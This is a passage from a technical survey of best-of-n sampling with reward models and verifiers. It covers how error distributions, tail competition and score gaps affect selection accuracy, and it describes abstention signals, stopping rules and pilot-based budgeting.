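With normal errors, p(s − 1)/p(s) equals exp(s − 1/2), which grows without limit as s increases. A higher score therefore makes the answer more likely to be right, so best-of-n keeps improving as n grows. The improvement is slow because the top score grows only as the square root of log n.

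The density of the Laplace distribution falls exponentially on both sides, so each additional point of error lowers it by the same factor, about 4.1 in this example. All scores above 1 are therefore equally good evidence, and accuracy levels off at 51% however many samples the model draws.

Student's t distribution with few degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed, so extreme values are much more common than in a normal or Laplace distribution. An error of 10 is then not much rarer than an error of 9, so a score of 10 is little evidence about the answer. The chance that the answer is right peaks at about 63%, at a score of about 1.6, then falls back towards 20%, the accuracy of a random pick, as the score rises. If best-of-n beats a random pick for at least one n, some finite n must be best.

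In the last column, the chance of a right answer falls below 20% and goes to zero. Wrong answers have lower scores on average, but very high scores are still more common among them because their errors vary more. The exponent of a normal error's density contains the term −s²/(2σ²), so at high enough scores a difference in σ outweighs any fixed advantage in quality. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that when errors are normal and their spread depends on answer quality, best-of-n converges on answers of the quality with the largest spread. If the scorer is least precise about bad answers, best-of-n eventually selects them and does worse than a random pick.

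They also show that when errors are independent, Q never falls if the logarithm of the error density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors. For any other density, Q falls for some pair of quality levels. Even a tiny heavy-tailed component eventually brings the value back to the average. This happens even to a scorer that is normally distributed around the truth 99.9% of the time and makes occasional wild errors, although its decline comes much later.

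Selection with a verifier that only accepts or rejects also plateaus, at the ceiling Iyengar proved, but it does so because the verifier cannot rank the answers it accepts. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) show in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that, for some methods using such verdicts, the shortfall from ideal selection depends on the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The shortfall levels off once the method is allowed to depart far enough from the language model's own distribution. A continuous score avoids ties among accepted answers, but selection can then go wrong among the highest-scoring answers.

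### Tests and earlier results on heavy tails

Gui and colleagues tested these predictions in simulations where they knew the true quality. For each combination of error type and correlation between score and quality, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. With normal errors, the value rose up to n = 512. With Laplace errors, it never showed a reliable decline. With Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, it declined at all six correlations they tried, from 0.5 to 0.95, though a higher correlation moved and weakened the decline.

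The simulations also show that a decline can take more than 512 samples to appear. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom are heavy-tailed in theory, but the value was still rising at that point. In a separate calculation with half the answers right, the best n was 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and 22 to 24 for five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed the best n, which depends largely on how heavy the tail is. The size of the errors mainly determines how high the peak is.

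When the errors were normal but larger for bad answers, the value declined reliably at four of the six correlations, in one case to well below that of a random pick. One of the failing scorers had a rank accuracy of 82.8%, which would imply a recovery of about 86% if scores and quality were jointly normal.

These results extend earlier work on training by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024). In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, they studied what happens to true quality when a method pushes a flawed score very high. They also considered keeping only answers that score above a threshold, which is close to best-of-n with many samples. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the kept answers returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of quality and have a tail thinner than any exponential,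 and quality has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. Laplace errors meet neither condition, which is consistent with the plateau that Gui and colleagues found for bounded quality.

A common safeguard is to limit the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of returned answers departs from the original model's. Best-of-n limits this divergence automatically. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a bound of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for 64 samples. But Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original, with answers no better than before.

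Kwa and colleagues' measurements are somewhat more reassuring. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. When the same model scored random strings of tokens, the result was ambiguous. A light-tailed distribution of scores suggests light-tailed errors, but it does not show that errors are independent of quality, and they think the errors probably are not. The scores in the last column of the table above would also look light-tailed, since they are a mixture of two normal distributions, yet that scorer ends up selecting only wrong answers.

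### Right and wrong answers compete for the top score

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* reaches similar conclusions without defining an error. It considers questions whose answers are either right or wrong, and uses one distribution for the scores of right answers and another for the scores of wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest score among the right answers is higher than the highest score among the wrong ones.

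Whether a second sample helps depends on rank accuracy alone. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, and q the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. With two samples, the pick is right if both answers are right, or if only one is and it gets the higher score. The probability of this is p² + 2p(1 − p)q, so the gain over a single sample is

p² + 2p(1 − p)q − p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

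This is positive whenever q is above one half, so for two samples, good ranking does mean good selection on this kind of question.

When n is large, the highest score comes from the group with the stronger upper tail. If scores are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ · √(2 log n). This approximation follows from a fact given in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), that √(2 log n) is an upper bound on the expected maximum of n standard normal draws and the difference vanishes as n grows. The mean contributes a fixed amount while the contribution of σ keeps growing, so the group with the larger standard deviation eventually gets the top score, even if its mean is lower. The means decide the outcome only if the standard deviations are equal.

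Combining the early and late trends gives four patterns, which match the four scenarios that Khalaf and colleagues listed.

| Pattern as n grows | Accuracy from n = 1 to n = 2 | Accuracy in the limit | Right answers' scores, if normal | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises | 100% | Higher mean, at least equal variance | 18% |
| Overoptimization | Rises | 0% | Higher mean, smaller variance | 71% |
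| Delayed improvement | Falls | 100% | Lower mean, larger variance | 1% |
| Steady decline | Falls | 0% | Lower mean, at most equal variance | 10% |

The last column shows how often each condition was met, based on the means and variances that *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* reports for real reward models. It does not measure how often accuracy followed the pattern.

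### The crossover point

In the overoptimization pattern, right answers start with a higher mean and wrong answers catch up. Let the subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong. Setting the two approximate top scores equal gives

μ_c + σ_c · √(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w · √(2 log n)

and therefore

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Suppose that the scores of right answers have a standard deviation of 1 and those of wrong answers 1.5. With a mean gap of 1, the crossover n* is exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7 samples. With a gap of 2, it is exp(4/0.5) = e⁸, or about 3,000. Doubling the gap raises rank accuracy only from 71% to 87% but multiplies the crossover by about 400. n* is therefore hard to estimate. Measuring the gap as 2.2 instead of 2 would raise the estimate from about 3,000 to about 16,000.

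According to the paper, the formula gives the leading-order scale of the optimum, not its exact value, and this difference matters in practice. Assuming one answer in five is right, the quantile identity can be evaluated numerically for the two examples.

| Mean gap | n* | Best n | Accuracy at the best n | Accuracy at n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | about 6 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 3,000 | about 45 | 63% | 42% |

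In the first case, n* is close to the best number of samples. At 64 samples, accuracy is back down to 20%, no better than a random pick, and at 256 it is about 12%. In the second case, drawing 3,000 samples would mean using over sixty times the best number and getting a much less accurate answer.

Part of the discrepancy arises because the formula ignores the number of answers in each group. A fifth of the samples are right and four fifths are wrong, so the two top scores come from n/5 and 4n/5 draws. Using these counts in the logarithms moves the second crossover from 3,000 to about 110. In the first case, the corrected equation has no solution, because by this estimate wrong answers are ahead from the start. The crossover marks where the typical top scores of the two groups are equal, but accuracy can start to fall well before that point, so even a precise crossover would not be the optimum.

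*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* reports that n* agreed well with the best budget in its simulations, and it bases a stopping rule that needs no labels on the formula. The two examples suggest that this agreement depends on the parameters and that n* is least reliable as a stopping point when the two groups are well separated.

### Why the two theories agree about normal scores

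Gui and colleagues prove that independent normal errors never make best-of-n worse. Best-of-n can still end up selecting only wrong answers when right and wrong answers both have normal scores, because the errors may not be independent. If the scores of right answers have a standard deviation of 1 and those of wrong answers 1.5, the size of the error depends on whether the answer is right. The last column of the table of errors shows this case, using the same numbers as the example with a mean gap of 1.

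With equal standard deviations, the error has the same distribution for both groups. Both theories then predict that accuracy rises towards 100%, provided that right answers have the higher mean. With unequal ones, Gui and colleagues derive the same condition as the competition theory by comparing the densities of the two groups. At high scores, the logarithm of their ratio is approximately

(s² / 2) · (1/σ_w² − 1/σ_c²)

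If σ_w is larger than σ_c, this goes to minus infinity as s rises, and almost every answer with an extreme score is wrong. If σ_w is smaller, almost every such answer is right. The theories are consistent in this case, though the additive model also handles degrees of quality.

In 71% of the cases in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scores met the condition for overoptimization: right answers had the higher mean and wrong answers the larger variance. This would make best-of-n likely to fail on most problems if scores were normally distributed, but many sets of scores did not fit a normal distribution. In the paper's tests on MATH problems, a normal distribution fit only 45% of the sets of right answers and 23% of the sets of wrong answers scored by one of the Skywork reward models.

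Variance also reflects very low scores, which cannot win a best-of-n selection. On GSM8K, the paper reports that the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail on the low side than on the high side for all six reward models. Much of their extra variance may therefore come from answers that the scorer correctly placed at the bottom. This could help explain why Gui and colleagues found that actual declines were rare in the pools they tested. The overall mean and variance of each group can't show whether wrong answers dominate the top scores, so someone has to label the top-ranked answers to find out.

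## The view that scores alone show when to trust a selection

Labelling top-ranked answers takes time and money, but best-of-n already scores every candidate. If the set of scores looked recognizably different when the pick was right than when it was wrong, a system could use the scores to decide whether to return the pick or abstain, for instance by passing the prompt to a person or drawing more samples. Uesato and colleagues (2022) did an early version of this for grade-school mathematics, abstaining when the reward model's score was low.

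A reward model trained on pairs learns how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another, as well as which one they prefer. An answer that is clearly better than the rest should therefore score well ahead of them, while answers that are about equally good should have similar scores. Best-of-n ignores the size of these gaps, although using it takes no labels and almost no compute.

### Four signals from one set of scores

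Suppose four answers to prompt A score 6.0, 5.8, 5.6 and 5.4, and four answers to prompt B score 2.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The table gives four possible signals of how far to trust each pick, and how each changes when the scores shift or stretch.

| Signal | Prompt A | Prompt B | Add 10 to every score | Double every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 6.0 | 2.0 | Rises by 10 | Doubles |
| Gap to the second score | 0.2 | 1.5 | Unchanged | Doubles |
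| Gap to the mean | 0.3 | 1.2 | Unchanged | Doubles |
| Gap to the second score, in standard deviations | 0.9 | 2.2 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The pick for prompt A has the higher top score, but the pick for prompt B has the larger gap on all three measures. The three gaps can also rank picks differently. One terrible answer lowers the mean, which widens the gap between the mean and the top score but leaves the gap between the top two answers unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation makes scorers with different scales comparable, but it also makes small leads hard to detect. Scores of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 give the same standardized gap, 2.3, as scores of 10, 0, 0 and 0.

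Jiang and colleagues explain the difference between the top score and the gaps by splitting each score into two parts:

s(y | x) = b(x) + r(y | x)

Here b(x) is an offset that all candidates for prompt x share, and r(y | x) is the part of the score specific to candidate y. The top score includes b(x), but subtracting the second score from it cancels the offset. The offset also cancels in any other weighted sum of the candidates' scores whose weights add up to zero, such as the gap between the top score and the mean. Comparing the candidates for a prompt therefore cannot recover b(x).

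### Endorsing the leader or judging the whole set

Losing the offset can help when deciding whether to endorse the leading candidate. That decision depends on how clearly the candidate beats its rivals, which is harder to see if the offset varies between prompts for irrelevant reasons, such as prompt length. Losing the offset can hurt when deciding whether any candidate is usable, since low scores for all candidates can mean that all of them are bad.

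Jiang and colleagues tested both decisions on systems that rank a fixed list of candidates. Exomiser, a tool that ranks genes as possible causes of a patient's symptoms, ranked the right candidate first for 13.3% of patients with ultra-rare diseases. Among the 10% of these patients with the largest gap, it was right 29.0% of the time. The top score gave no usable threshold. In another system, the researchers could compute the shared offset and subtract it. After rescaling, the top score worked as well as the gap, which supports their explanation.

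To test the other decision, whether any candidate is valid, they hid the relevant documents from a search system on some queries and tried to detect those queries from the scores. This time the gap was the worst of three signals. It was also never the best signal on a task that links medical terms to database entries.

Abstention can only choose among picks the system has already made, which limits the accuracy that even a perfect signal can achieve. If the system's pick is right on a share p of prompts and it answers a share c of all prompts, its accuracy on those it answers is at most p/c. The eight small language models that Jiang and colleagues tested named the right ultra-rare disease first in at most 4.6% of cases. If such a model answers a tenth of the cases, its accuracy on them cannot exceed 46%.

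Exomiser's candidates are all different, but in best-of-n the two top-scoring samples from a language model are often identical, so the gap between their scores compares an answer with itself. LLM judges that score on a coarse scale have a similar problem, because the gap is zero whenever the top score is tied, as it usually was for GPT-5 in Landesberg's tests.

### From a gap to a probability

The Bradley-Terry formula from the first section (the sigmoid function) converts a score gap of 1 between two answers into a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 3 into a 95% chance.

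This formula compares an answer with one rival, but the winner of best-of-n has n − 1 rivals. The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula to several answers by dividing exp(top score) by the sum of exp(score) over all candidates. An answer that leads a single rival by 3 points has a 95% chance of being the annotator's favorite. With the same 3-point lead over 63 equally scored rivals, its chance is exp(3)/(exp(3) + 63), or 24%. Even the annotator's favorite can be incorrect, since all 64 answers could be wrong.

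Both formulas hold only if the scorer is calibrated, meaning that answers with a predicted 73% chance of winning win 73% of the time. A scorer can rank answers well without being calibrated. Multiplying every score by three leaves each pick unchanged, but it turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 3, which raises the predicted chance of winning from 73% to 95%.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2. They used the Plackett-Luce formula to compute the probability that each of the four answers to a prompt is the best, grouped similar predictions, and averaged the difference between predicted and actual frequency over the groups. Models with high benchmark scores tended to be better calibrated, but the correlation was imperfect. It was weakest in mathematics and in following precise instructions, the tasks for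 which people most often want to pick the one right answer. A small mistake on these tasks can make an answer completely wrong, and Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is less informative about correctness there.

Calibration can also fail in a way that rescaling can't fix. Suppose one right answer has quality 1, one wrong answer has quality 0, and the scorer adds an independent error with standard deviation 1 to each. The table shows the chance that the higher-scored answer is right.

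| Score gap | Normal errors | Student's t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 87% |
| 2 | 88% | 93% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 69% |

With normal errors, these chances are exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities. With heavy-tailed errors, a moderate score gap is good evidence, but a very large one more often comes from a single extreme error. Accepting only picks with a gap above some threshold would then become less reliable as the threshold rises. The most trustworthy picks would have a gap of about 2, but nobody could work that out from the scores without knowing how the errors are distributed.

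### How gaps change as samples are added

A threshold on the gap also has to take account of n. Suppose that a model draws n answers one after another. The last one has a 1/n chance of being the highest-scoring, and if it is, it raises the top score by the gap between the two best answers. The average increase in the top score is therefore the average gap divided by n, which gives

expected gap = n · (m(n) − m(n − 1))

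where m(n) is the expected top score of n draws. The formula holds for any score distribution with a finite mean. The table applies it to three distributions, with gaps in standard deviations of the score.

| Sample budget n | Normal scores | Laplace scores | Student's t scores, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 1.13 |

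With four samples, the three distributions give similar gaps. As the number of samples grows, the gap shrinks for normal scores, levels off for Laplace scores and keeps growing for heavy-tailed ones. A gap of one standard deviation is therefore unremarkable with four samples, but with 64 it is much larger than normal scores usually produce.

A lone score far above the rest may mean that the model wrote one unusually good answer, as happens on a hard problem it rarely solves, or that the scorer made one unusually large error. The spread of the scores is similarly ambiguous, as a later section explains.

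### Tests of whether larger gaps mean better choices

Several recent studies have found that scorers are more accurate when their scores are further apart. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on users' reactions in ordinary chatbot conversations. The two versions of their model chose the better answer in 77.0% and 78.4% of pairs from the benchmark RM-Bench. Accuracy rose to 87% on pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.2, which were about half of the total.

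WildReward's scores run from 1 to 4 and come from a different training method, so the Bradley-Terry formula, which would turn a gap of 0.2 into only a 55% chance of being right, does not apply to them. To obtain probabilities, Peng and colleagues fitted a two-parameter sigmoid to half of the labelled pairs. On the other half, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 for an older reward model, ArmoRM. They therefore needed labels to convert the gap into a probability, although the gap ranked the pairs usefully without them.

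*CAMEL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a judge that compares two answers and outputs one of two verdicts. The paper measures confidence as the difference between the verdicts' log-probabilities, and the judge's accuracy rose sharply with this difference. These results come from examples in the judge's own training data, where confidence may be more reliable than on new prompts.

Two studies of Jev, a model that gives a probability with each decision, show how much a confidence threshold's usefulness varies between tasks. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) raised the threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 on three tasks.

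| Task | Accuracy at 0.70 | Accuracy at 0.95 | Share of cases kept at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer | 94.9% | 99.2% | 28.0% |
| Choosing between two answers | 78.7% | 86.7% | 38.2% |
| Rating one answer | 46.9% | 69.3% | 1.7% |

The higher threshold helped on all three tasks, but almost no ratings met it. *Jev-ToM* (2026) applied a single confidence threshold of 0.90 to several benchmarks that test reasoning about other people's beliefs. Jev kept about 47% of its answers on both ToMATO and SimpleToM, but the error rate among those answers was 1.8% on ToMATO and 34.9% on SimpleToM. Someone who saw only the confidence values would have had no sign that the error rate was almost twenty times as high on SimpleToM.

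All these tests concern single answers or pairs. The pick from a large sample is harder to judge because selection favors answers whose scores are too high. In *UniScale* (2026), which covered 105,840 answers to 210 questions, a verifier scored a random right answer above a random wrong one 81% of the time. Many of the wrong answers had low scores, so best-of-n would rarely return them. To decide whether to accept a pick, the verifier has to tell right from wrong among answers that nearly all score high, and the 81% figure may not hold for those.

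*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing real selections, though its method combines scores with voting. The method samples several solutions and gives each one a vote weighted by its score. It selects the final answer with the most weight and uses that answer's share of the total weight as the confidence. This avoids the problem of identical answers because their votes are added together.

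They also prove when abstention helps. Let p be the accuracy without abstention, S_c the share of right picks whose confidence passes the threshold, and S_e the share of wrong picks that pass it. The accuracy of the picks that the system returns is then

p · S_c / (p · S_c + (1 − p) · S_e)

Accuracy on the answered problems is higher than p only if S_c is larger than S_e. If wrong picks are as confident as right ones, no threshold improves accuracy. On GSM8K, weighted voting was right 87.4% of the time, and abstaining on fewer than 5% of the problems raised this to 90.1%. Those figures imply that the system withheld about a quarter of its wrong answers and at most 2% or so of its right ones. However, Gu and colleagues used labelled problems to set the threshold, and estimating S_c and S_e also requires labels.

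### Stopping when the scores form two groups

Scores could also help decide how many samples to draw. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada turn the crossover formula from the previous section into a stopping rule. The formula needs the mean and standard deviation of the scores of right and wrong answers, which are unknown without labels. The rule estimates them in five steps:

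1. Draw answers one at a time and score each of them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to all scores so far. This gives a mean, a standard deviation and a share of the answers for each component.
3. Treat the component with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones.
4. If the lower component has the larger standard deviation, compute the crossover n*. Otherwise, keep sampling.
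5. Stop once there are at least 32 answers and n* is no larger than the number drawn. Return the answer with the highest score.

For example, suppose the higher component has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the lower one has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The crossover is exp(2² / (2 · 1²)), or about 7, so the rule stops at its minimum of 32. If the higher mean were 3, the crossover would be about 90, and sampling would continue to that point. If the lower component had a standard deviation of 0.4, the rule would use the whole budget.

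The researchers tested the rule on pools of 10,000 answers per problem from mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Their main test used RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model especially prone to overoptimization. On datasets where accuracy fell as n grew, the rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n and used far fewer samples. Where accuracy kept rising, stopping early did not improve it. The researchers needed labels to tell these two kinds of dataset apart.

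The assumption in step 3 matters most. A mixture fit always returns two components, even if every answer is wrong. The components might then separate long answers from short ones, and the rule would treat one group as correct. Yano and colleagues say such misassignment is rare in practice because the reward models are good enough, and they add a safeguard against it. They also acknowledge that the rule needs further study when scores do not form two groups, when wrong answers score higher on average, or when scores are far from normal, as many in their own data were.

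The minimum of 32 samples is another weakness. Yano and colleagues chose it because their approximation is inaccurate for smaller samples, but accuracy can peak much earlier, as in the previous section's example with a mean gap of 1. Stopping after the peak does not remove a wrong answer that already has the top score. With a mean gap of 2, the crossover lay far beyond the best budget, so the rule would sample far too long even with perfect estimates. Correcting for the sizes of the two groups would reduce this error, but they found that the correction hardly changed accuracy in their experiments and left it out.

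Underestimates also matter more than overestimates. The rule checks its estimate after each new answer and stops the first time the estimate is low enough, so a single underestimate can end sampling for good, while an overestimate only delays the decision until the next check.

### Adjusting the selection to the tail of the scores

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) draws a fixed number of samples and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring answers a larger chance. The scores for each prompt determine how much larger that chance is.

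The method first scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1. It sorts them from highest to lowest as r₁, r₂ and so on, and applies a version of the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring the tail of a distribution, to the K + 1 highest:

κ = average over i = 1, …, K of log((1 − r_{K+1}) / (1 − r_i))

In the experiments, K was the square root of the number of samples. A large κ means that many answers score close to the maximum of 1. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, but the term was used above for a few extreme scores that lie far from the rest.

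The next step converts κ into a number between 1 and 2, α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a setting. Each answer with score r then gets the weight

(1 + (α − 1) · r/λ)^(1/(α − 1))

where λ is a second setting. As α approaches 1, this becomes exp(r/λ), which strongly favors the highest scores. At α = 2, it is 1 + r/λ, which favors them only slightly. With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.95 is about 12 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.70 under the exponential weights, but only 1.3 times as likely under the linear ones. The method is therefore more cautious when many answers score near the maximum. Hsu and colleagues derive this from an upper bound on the loss compared with ideal selection.

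An example with 16 samples, so that K is 4, and κ₀ = 0.1 shows what the estimator responds to.

| Five highest scores | κ | α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.82 |
| 0.60, 0.59, 0.58, 0.57, 0.55 | 0.08 | 1.45 |
| 0.95, 0.70, 0.69, 0.68, 0.67 | 0.52 | 1.84 |

The first two rows have identical gaps between scores, but every score in the second is 0.35 lower, and its α is much smaller. The method therefore depends on each prompt's score offset, which training on pairs does not determine. The estimator also gives almost the same α to the first and third rows, although one has a tight group of scores at the top and the other has a single score far ahead, which raises a quite different question about errors.

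Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MATH, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, with three small language models and four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. They varied the number of samples from 1 to 1,024. As the number grew, ordinary best-of-n and the exponential weights lost accuracy in many settings, and the linear weights stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher accuracy than the linear weights and avoided the decline seen with the other two. It showed the same advantage on general instructions, but that test used another reward model's scores as the "true" quality.

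They note that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, which covers most everyday uses of best-of-n. The formula for α is a heuristic, and κ₀ and K need validation. Scores that form several groups can also mislead the estimator, yet the stopping rule works best when right and wrong answers form two separate groups. Yano and colleagues make a related objection to any method that looks at the tail of all scores together. Best-of-n can keep improving when the tail is heavy, provided that right answers dominate the tail, and the combined scores do not show whether they do.

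### A reward model with a zero point

None of these methods can reliably detect that every candidate is bad if the scorer has an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Peng and colleagues measured this weakness with 948 conversations in which users had reacted positively or negatively to an answer. Reward models trained on pairs were clearly worse than WildReward at scoring well-received answers above poorly received ones from other conversations.

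Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, change the training data to fix the offset. Their annotators see several answers and can also reject all of them. The model gives this extra option a score of zero, so the probability of choosing answer i becomes

exp(R_i) / (1 + exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_J))

where J is the number of answers shown. The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), the term for rejecting everything. R_i is then the logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses the answer over rejecting all of them. Adding 100 to every answer's score would now change the predicted choices, so training determines the offset. A positive score means that the answer is acceptable for its prompt, and a negative one that it is not. The standard can differ between prompts, since people may demand more of a factual answer than of a poem.

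Selection still introduces bias when scores have a zero point. If all candidates are bad, each new one is another chance for a scoring error to push a bad answer above zero. Rho and Lee tested this with a small language model that was meant to continue movie reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true quality, and simulated annotators made the choices. The reward model accepted 104 unacceptable picks with one sample and 210 with 32, even though average quality improved.

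Their remedy is to raise the threshold as n increases. They first use the reward model itself to find hard prompts, on which the generator rarely produces an acceptable answer, and score many answers to them. Suppose 90% of these scores are below zero, so a single answer has a 10% chance of passing a threshold of zero. For 32 samples, the method sets the threshold so that 99.67% of the scores, or 0.9^(1/32), fall below it. The best of 32 answers to a hard prompt then has the same 10% chance of passing. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.60 after 16 samples and 0.75 after 32.

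Sampling in two batches of 16, and stopping after the first if an answer passed, reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63. The share of accepted answers that were acceptable rose from 88.0% to 94.3%. These figures imply that the number of accepted answers fell from about 1,750 to 1,100, and that the stricter threshold also rejected roughly a third of the good picks. Both totals exceed the 1,000 test prompts the paper mentions, so the proportions are safer to use than the counts. A simpler version that stops at the first batch with a score above zero was 22% faster than ordinary best-of-32, but it lacks the higher threshold's protection against false acceptances.

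This is a more principled way to judge whether any candidate is usable than a threshold on an ordinary reward model's top score. But it needs labels for training instead of selection, and so far it has been tested only on one simple task with simulated annotators. The threshold also controls how often hard prompts pass, whether or not the accepted answers are good. If most of the highest-scoring answers are wrong, a stricter threshold can increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

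### Choosing between the signals

Jiang and colleagues prove that someone with a trained scorer and no labels cannot determine from the scores alone which signal to use. Their example needs only two candidates per prompt. Let U and V be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The top score is U and the second score is U − V, so the gap between them is V, which is independent of the top score.

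Two possible worlds could have exactly these scores. In the first, the leader is right whenever the gap is above one half, and in the second, whenever the top score is above one half. The leader is right half the time in both. A system that answers only the half of the prompts with the largest gaps is always right in the first world and right half the time in the second. If it uses the top score instead, the results are reversed. Since the scores have the same distribution in both worlds, no calculation on them can reveal which world the system is in. The proof covers any method that uses only a single scorer's outputs, but not methods that read the answers or alter the scorer's inputs.

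## The view that a scorer must be checked on labelled examples first

In the example by Jiang and colleagues, the leader is right either whenever the gap is above one half or whenever the top score is. One label is enough to tell which rule holds, if it comes from the half of prompts where only one of the two signals is above one half. Real scorers can fail in many more than two ways, so a real check needs more labels. People who hold the most cautious view therefore run a pilot, a small trial on labelled examples, before they draw a large number of samples.

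A comparison by Iyengar shows that the better scorer for one task can be the worse one for another, so the labels should come from the task at hand. It used answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and a score called Weaver, which combines many weaker scorers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by LLM judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver's top answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

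### The ceiling for a scorer that accepts or rejects

The simplest scorer to analyze accepts or rejects each answer, after which the system returns a random accepted one. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, t the chance that the scorer accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A new answer is right and accepted with probability tp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). Every accepted answer is therefore right with probability

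tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

A random pick among the accepted answers has the same chance of being right, however many there are. More samples only make it more likely that the scorer accepts at least one. If s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance of accepting any given answer, then

success with n samples = tp/s · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

If 20% of answers are right (p = 0.2) and the scorer accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1), then 18% of all answers are right and accepted, and 8% are wrong and accepted. The ceiling is the share of accepted answers that are right, which is 0.18/0.26, or 69%.

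| Sample budget n | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% |
| 8 | 83% | 63% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 69% |

After 16 samples, nearly all further compute is wasted. A better scorer would raise the ceiling, mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. Accepting every right answer would raise it only to 71%, while halving the false acceptance rate would raise it to 82%. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the ceiling formula by tp shows that the scorer affects the ceiling only through f/t, the ratio of its false acceptance rate to its true acceptance rate. Since t is usually close to 1, most of the room for improvement is in f.

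A pilot must therefore measure f precisely. If the scorer accepts 10 of 100 labelled wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 4% to 16%, which puts the ceiling between 59% and 85%. With 1,000 wrong answers and the same acceptance rate, the range for the ceiling narrows to between 65% and 73%. The uncertainty is larger if many answers are to the same question, because a scorer that accepts one wrong answer is likely to accept similar ones. A thousand answers to fifty questions therefore contain less information than a thousand answers to different questions.

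The ceiling also depends on how p varies between questions. Suppose p is 0.02 on half the questions and 0.38 on the other half, which still averages 0.2. The ceilings for the two halves are 16% and 85%, and their average is 50% instead of 69%. A pilot with one answer per question would find the average p but miss this variation.

### From pilot counts to a budget

The pilot in SPLIT, Iyengar's method, has only 8 to 64 labelled answers to each calibration question, so the raw counts are noisy. If the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, it will get all of its first eight attempts wrong 43% of the time, so a count of zero does not mean that the model can never answer correctly. SPLIT fits a distribution of difficulty to the counts for all questions together, then uses it to adjust the estimate for each one. It estimates the scorer's acceptance rates from the same answers.

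The acceptance rates can also depend on difficulty, and ignoring this can make a forecast badly wrong. On GPQA, Iyengar used the pilot to predict how much accuracy would rise if a majority vote of nine judge calls replaced a single call. With 64 candidates per question, the actual gain was 4.8 percentage points. The method predicted 10.0 points when it used the judges' average acceptance rates over all questions, and 4.6 when it kept each calibration question's own answers and acceptance rates together.

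SPLIT then computes the expected success of every available plan, such as few samples from a large model or many from a small one, and chooses the best plan within the budget. Iyengar calibrated it on half of the tasks in each dataset and tested the chosen plans on the other half. Across mathematics, science, programming and software repair, the best version of SPLIT for each setting fell 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points short of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

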